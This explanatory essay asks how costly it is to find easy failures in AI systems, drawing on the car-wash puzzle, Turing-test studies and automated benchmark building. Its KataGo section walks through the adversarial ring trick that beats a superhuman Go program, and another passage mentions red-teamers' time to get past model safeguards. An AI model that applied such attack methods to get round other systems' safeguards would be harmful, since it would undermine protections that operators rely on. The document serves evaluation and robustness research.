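The car-wash puzzle began as a post on the social network Mastodon. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a user called Kevin tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, and the discussion on Hacker News drew 943 comments. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered incorrectly in all ten runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were right every time. So many well-known models failed the puzzle, but some of the best could already solve it while it was spreading.

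Finding more failures of the same kind takes almost no effort. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the wording and added two similar scenarios, and six of the seven models tested got only 9 of 108 prompts right. Hiding the distance moved every model towards the correct answer, so the short distance seems to mislead them. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, in which a prominent number leads models to overlook an unstated requirement, in this case that the car has to be at the car wash.

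The same model can pass or fail depending on how people test it. In *The Model Says Walk*, GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, giving driving a higher probability than walking in all six versions of the car-wash question. When Wunderlich asked it to choose an answer and give its reasoning, it chose driving in only one of ten runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied even more. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), it was right in 100 of 100 runs when the only added text was a short set of reasoning instructions. When the same instructions were inside two longer prompts of the kind a company might use in a product, it was right in 0 of 20 runs with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Anyone who reports that a model fails a puzzle therefore needs to publish the whole prompt, because otherwise a later apparent fix could be due to a change in the surrounding text.

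The other example is GPT-6 Astra, which played Minecraft for 141 hours in a September test by Vals AI and got further than any AI system had before. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that a monster then blew up the chest holding its best equipment, and the model did little except farm potatoes for the next several hours. Most players would probably have started collecting equipment again. But nobody gave people the same task under the same conditions, so this isn't a verified failure, and confirming it would be expensive at 141 hours of play.

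### Why a posted failure has no price

Kevin may have needed only a minute to write his question, but the time spent finding it includes the time of the many other people who tried odd questions on chatbots and had nothing worth posting. If 10,000 people each spent five minutes and together produced one puzzle as good as the car wash, finding it took more than 830 hours. If only 100 people tried, it took about eight hours. Both head counts are hypothetical, and a post that spreads online is consistent with either.

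Even careful critics have published incomplete records of their searches. Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), published all 157 of their formal tests, of which 70 were failures. The resulting figure of 2.2 tests per failure excludes prompts they had first tried on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded because it handled them well. They did not record how many they discarded, and for this reason they call their own totals "essentially meaningless". Davis's *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) likewise omits about ten correct answers to variations on one story.

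Marcus and Davis also had limited access to the models. OpenAI didn't let them use GPT-3 in 2020, so a colleague ran the tests for them. When another researcher lent them access to the image generator DALL-E 2, they tried only 14 prompts, to avoid imposing. A critic will find only the most obvious failures in 14 attempts, but may find many more, with less effort per failure, if access is unlimited.

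Posts establish that a failure existed on a certain date, and retests show roughly when it disappeared. To measure the cost of finding it, someone would have to record every attempt from the start, including the uninteresting ones.

### The Turing test as a timed search

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a questioner exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has a limited time to decide which is which. Posted failures come with no such time limit. Any question that people answer easily and the machine gets wrong could reveal the machine, so a questioner can treat the game as a search for such questions.

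Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the Turing test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) with students and paid online participants, who had five minutes per round. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of person, questioners took it for the human in 73% of rounds and caught it in only 27%, worse than guessing. When it had no such instructions, they caught it in 64%. The model was the same in both cases, so the detection rate depends heavily on its instructions.

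The questioners also weren't very good at searching. In 23% of rounds they picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, over a real person. Almost any factual question would have exposed it. Many people prefer to make small talk and judge the style of the replies, which is a bad way to look for failures even though it is a reasonable way to look for a person.

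Practice seems to help. In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2024), people were better at spotting the machine if they knew more about language models or had played more rounds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a wager, running to 2029, on a much tougher version of the test in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours.

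To measure how much effort it takes to find a failure, the organisers of these games would have to record the minute at which a questioner found the giveaway, and what it was. The giveaway may not be a failure, since a reply that arrives too fast or shows too much knowledge can also expose a machine. Five-minute detection rates alone aren't enough, because they can fall as models get better at imitating people, even if there are just as many easy questions that the models fail.

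Red-teamers, experts who test a model's safeguards by trying to get past them, record how long they take. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a rise in this time from minutes to hours between two models released six months apart. This time measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, not how well it does easy tasks.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a simple trick

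KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, which stayed unchanged. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The attacker is weak enough at Go that human amateurs can beat it. It wins by offering KataGo a small group of stones to surround. When KataGo does so, its own stones form a ring, which the attacker slowly surrounds from outside. A decent human player would see the threat coming, but KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the stones.

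Finding the trick took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo had. That is a lot for one weakness, but the search only had to be done once, and each further failure took no more than a game of Go. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program online without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

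KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against KataGo's patched version and about 80% against the other two. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring trick, so training had fixed particular examples but not the general weakness.

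KataGo's average strength was a poor guide to whether such a weakness existed. Ordinary opponents rarely build that position, and someone watching randomly chosen games could have gone a very long time without seeing KataGo lose a ring. The attacker found the weakness because it learned from each game which moves had brought it closer to winning. For the same reason, a low failure rate on randomly chosen easy tasks doesn't mean a directed search would be expensive.

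It is less clear how far this applies to language models. An opponent in Go can use many moves to steer the program into a position it has rarely encountered, while most easy tasks give the searcher a single question. A long conversation or an interactive benchmark is closer to a game. The rules of Go also determine the winner, so the attacker could play millions of games without a person checking the results. Outsiders can run KataGo freely on their own machines, which they can't do with most frontier models. The mistake is obvious to Go players, but spotting it isn't human-easy in this report's sense, because people have to learn Go first.

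### Machines that write the tasks

A machine can also lower the cost of a search by producing candidate tasks in bulk. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns records of programmers working with AI assistants into test tasks. The system groups the conversations and code changes that served a single goal. AI agents then rebuild the software and write a task description and tests for the answer. Another agent tries the task without seeing the original solution, which helps reveal unfair tests.

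The system found 338 usable episodes in 5,851 recorded conversations and kept 242 of them (72%) as finished tasks, in a set called CropChat. AI agents built the tasks, so the system's running time can't be compared with the hours GAIA's annotators worked. People had supplied the conversations for free by doing their normal work. Four engineers reviewed a sample of tasks from a related set, made from one company's private records, and accepted nearly all of them.

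The best combination of model and harness, Kimi K3 with OpenAI's Codex, passed 39.3% of its attempts at CropChat. At that rate, each apparent failure takes about 2.3 episodes. But some apparent failures are correct answers that faulty tests rejected. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge the answers to 30 tasks whose tests had needed revision. By its judgments, the final tests wrongly rejected 34% of one model's correct answers and 49% of another's, so 38% to 45% of the answers they rejected were correct. On these 30 tasks, each real failure would therefore take 1.6 to 1.8 times as many episodes as each apparent one. The judge can be wrong, and the rate of wrong rejections may be lower on the other tasks.

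Tasks that are cheap to produce can also be easier for models. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) added 30 tasks from an automated process to a set that people had mostly designed one at a time. The process starts with a working scientific or engineering program and runs it under different settings. The model gets six of the results and has to write a program that reproduces them and three hidden ones.

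GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of the 30 automated tasks but only 13 of the 47 hand-made ones. Finding one failure therefore took an average of five automated tasks or about 1.4 hand-made ones. For this model, automation saves money only if an automated task costs less than about 28% as much as a hand-made one. The two groups cover different kinds of work, so automation may not explain the gap.

Neither set contains tasks that people find easy. The typical CropChat solution changes 411 lines of code, and Li and colleagues give models three hours per task. Ding and colleagues showed with their CAPTCHAs that automated writing can also produce easy tasks, but people still have to try them. In the earlier worked example, a human check cost $6 and 60% of the checked tasks passed, so each verified failure would still cost $10 even if writing and testing were free. In the case where the model had improved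 and most of its remaining "failures" were faulty tasks, each would cost about $46.

Another model can remove some of the faulty tasks before people see them. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to check that each task's instructions matched its tests. That would save human checking time, but a model can't confirm that ordinary people find a task easy. If its estimates of human ability are wrong for certain kinds of task, it could also discard tasks that the searchers want.
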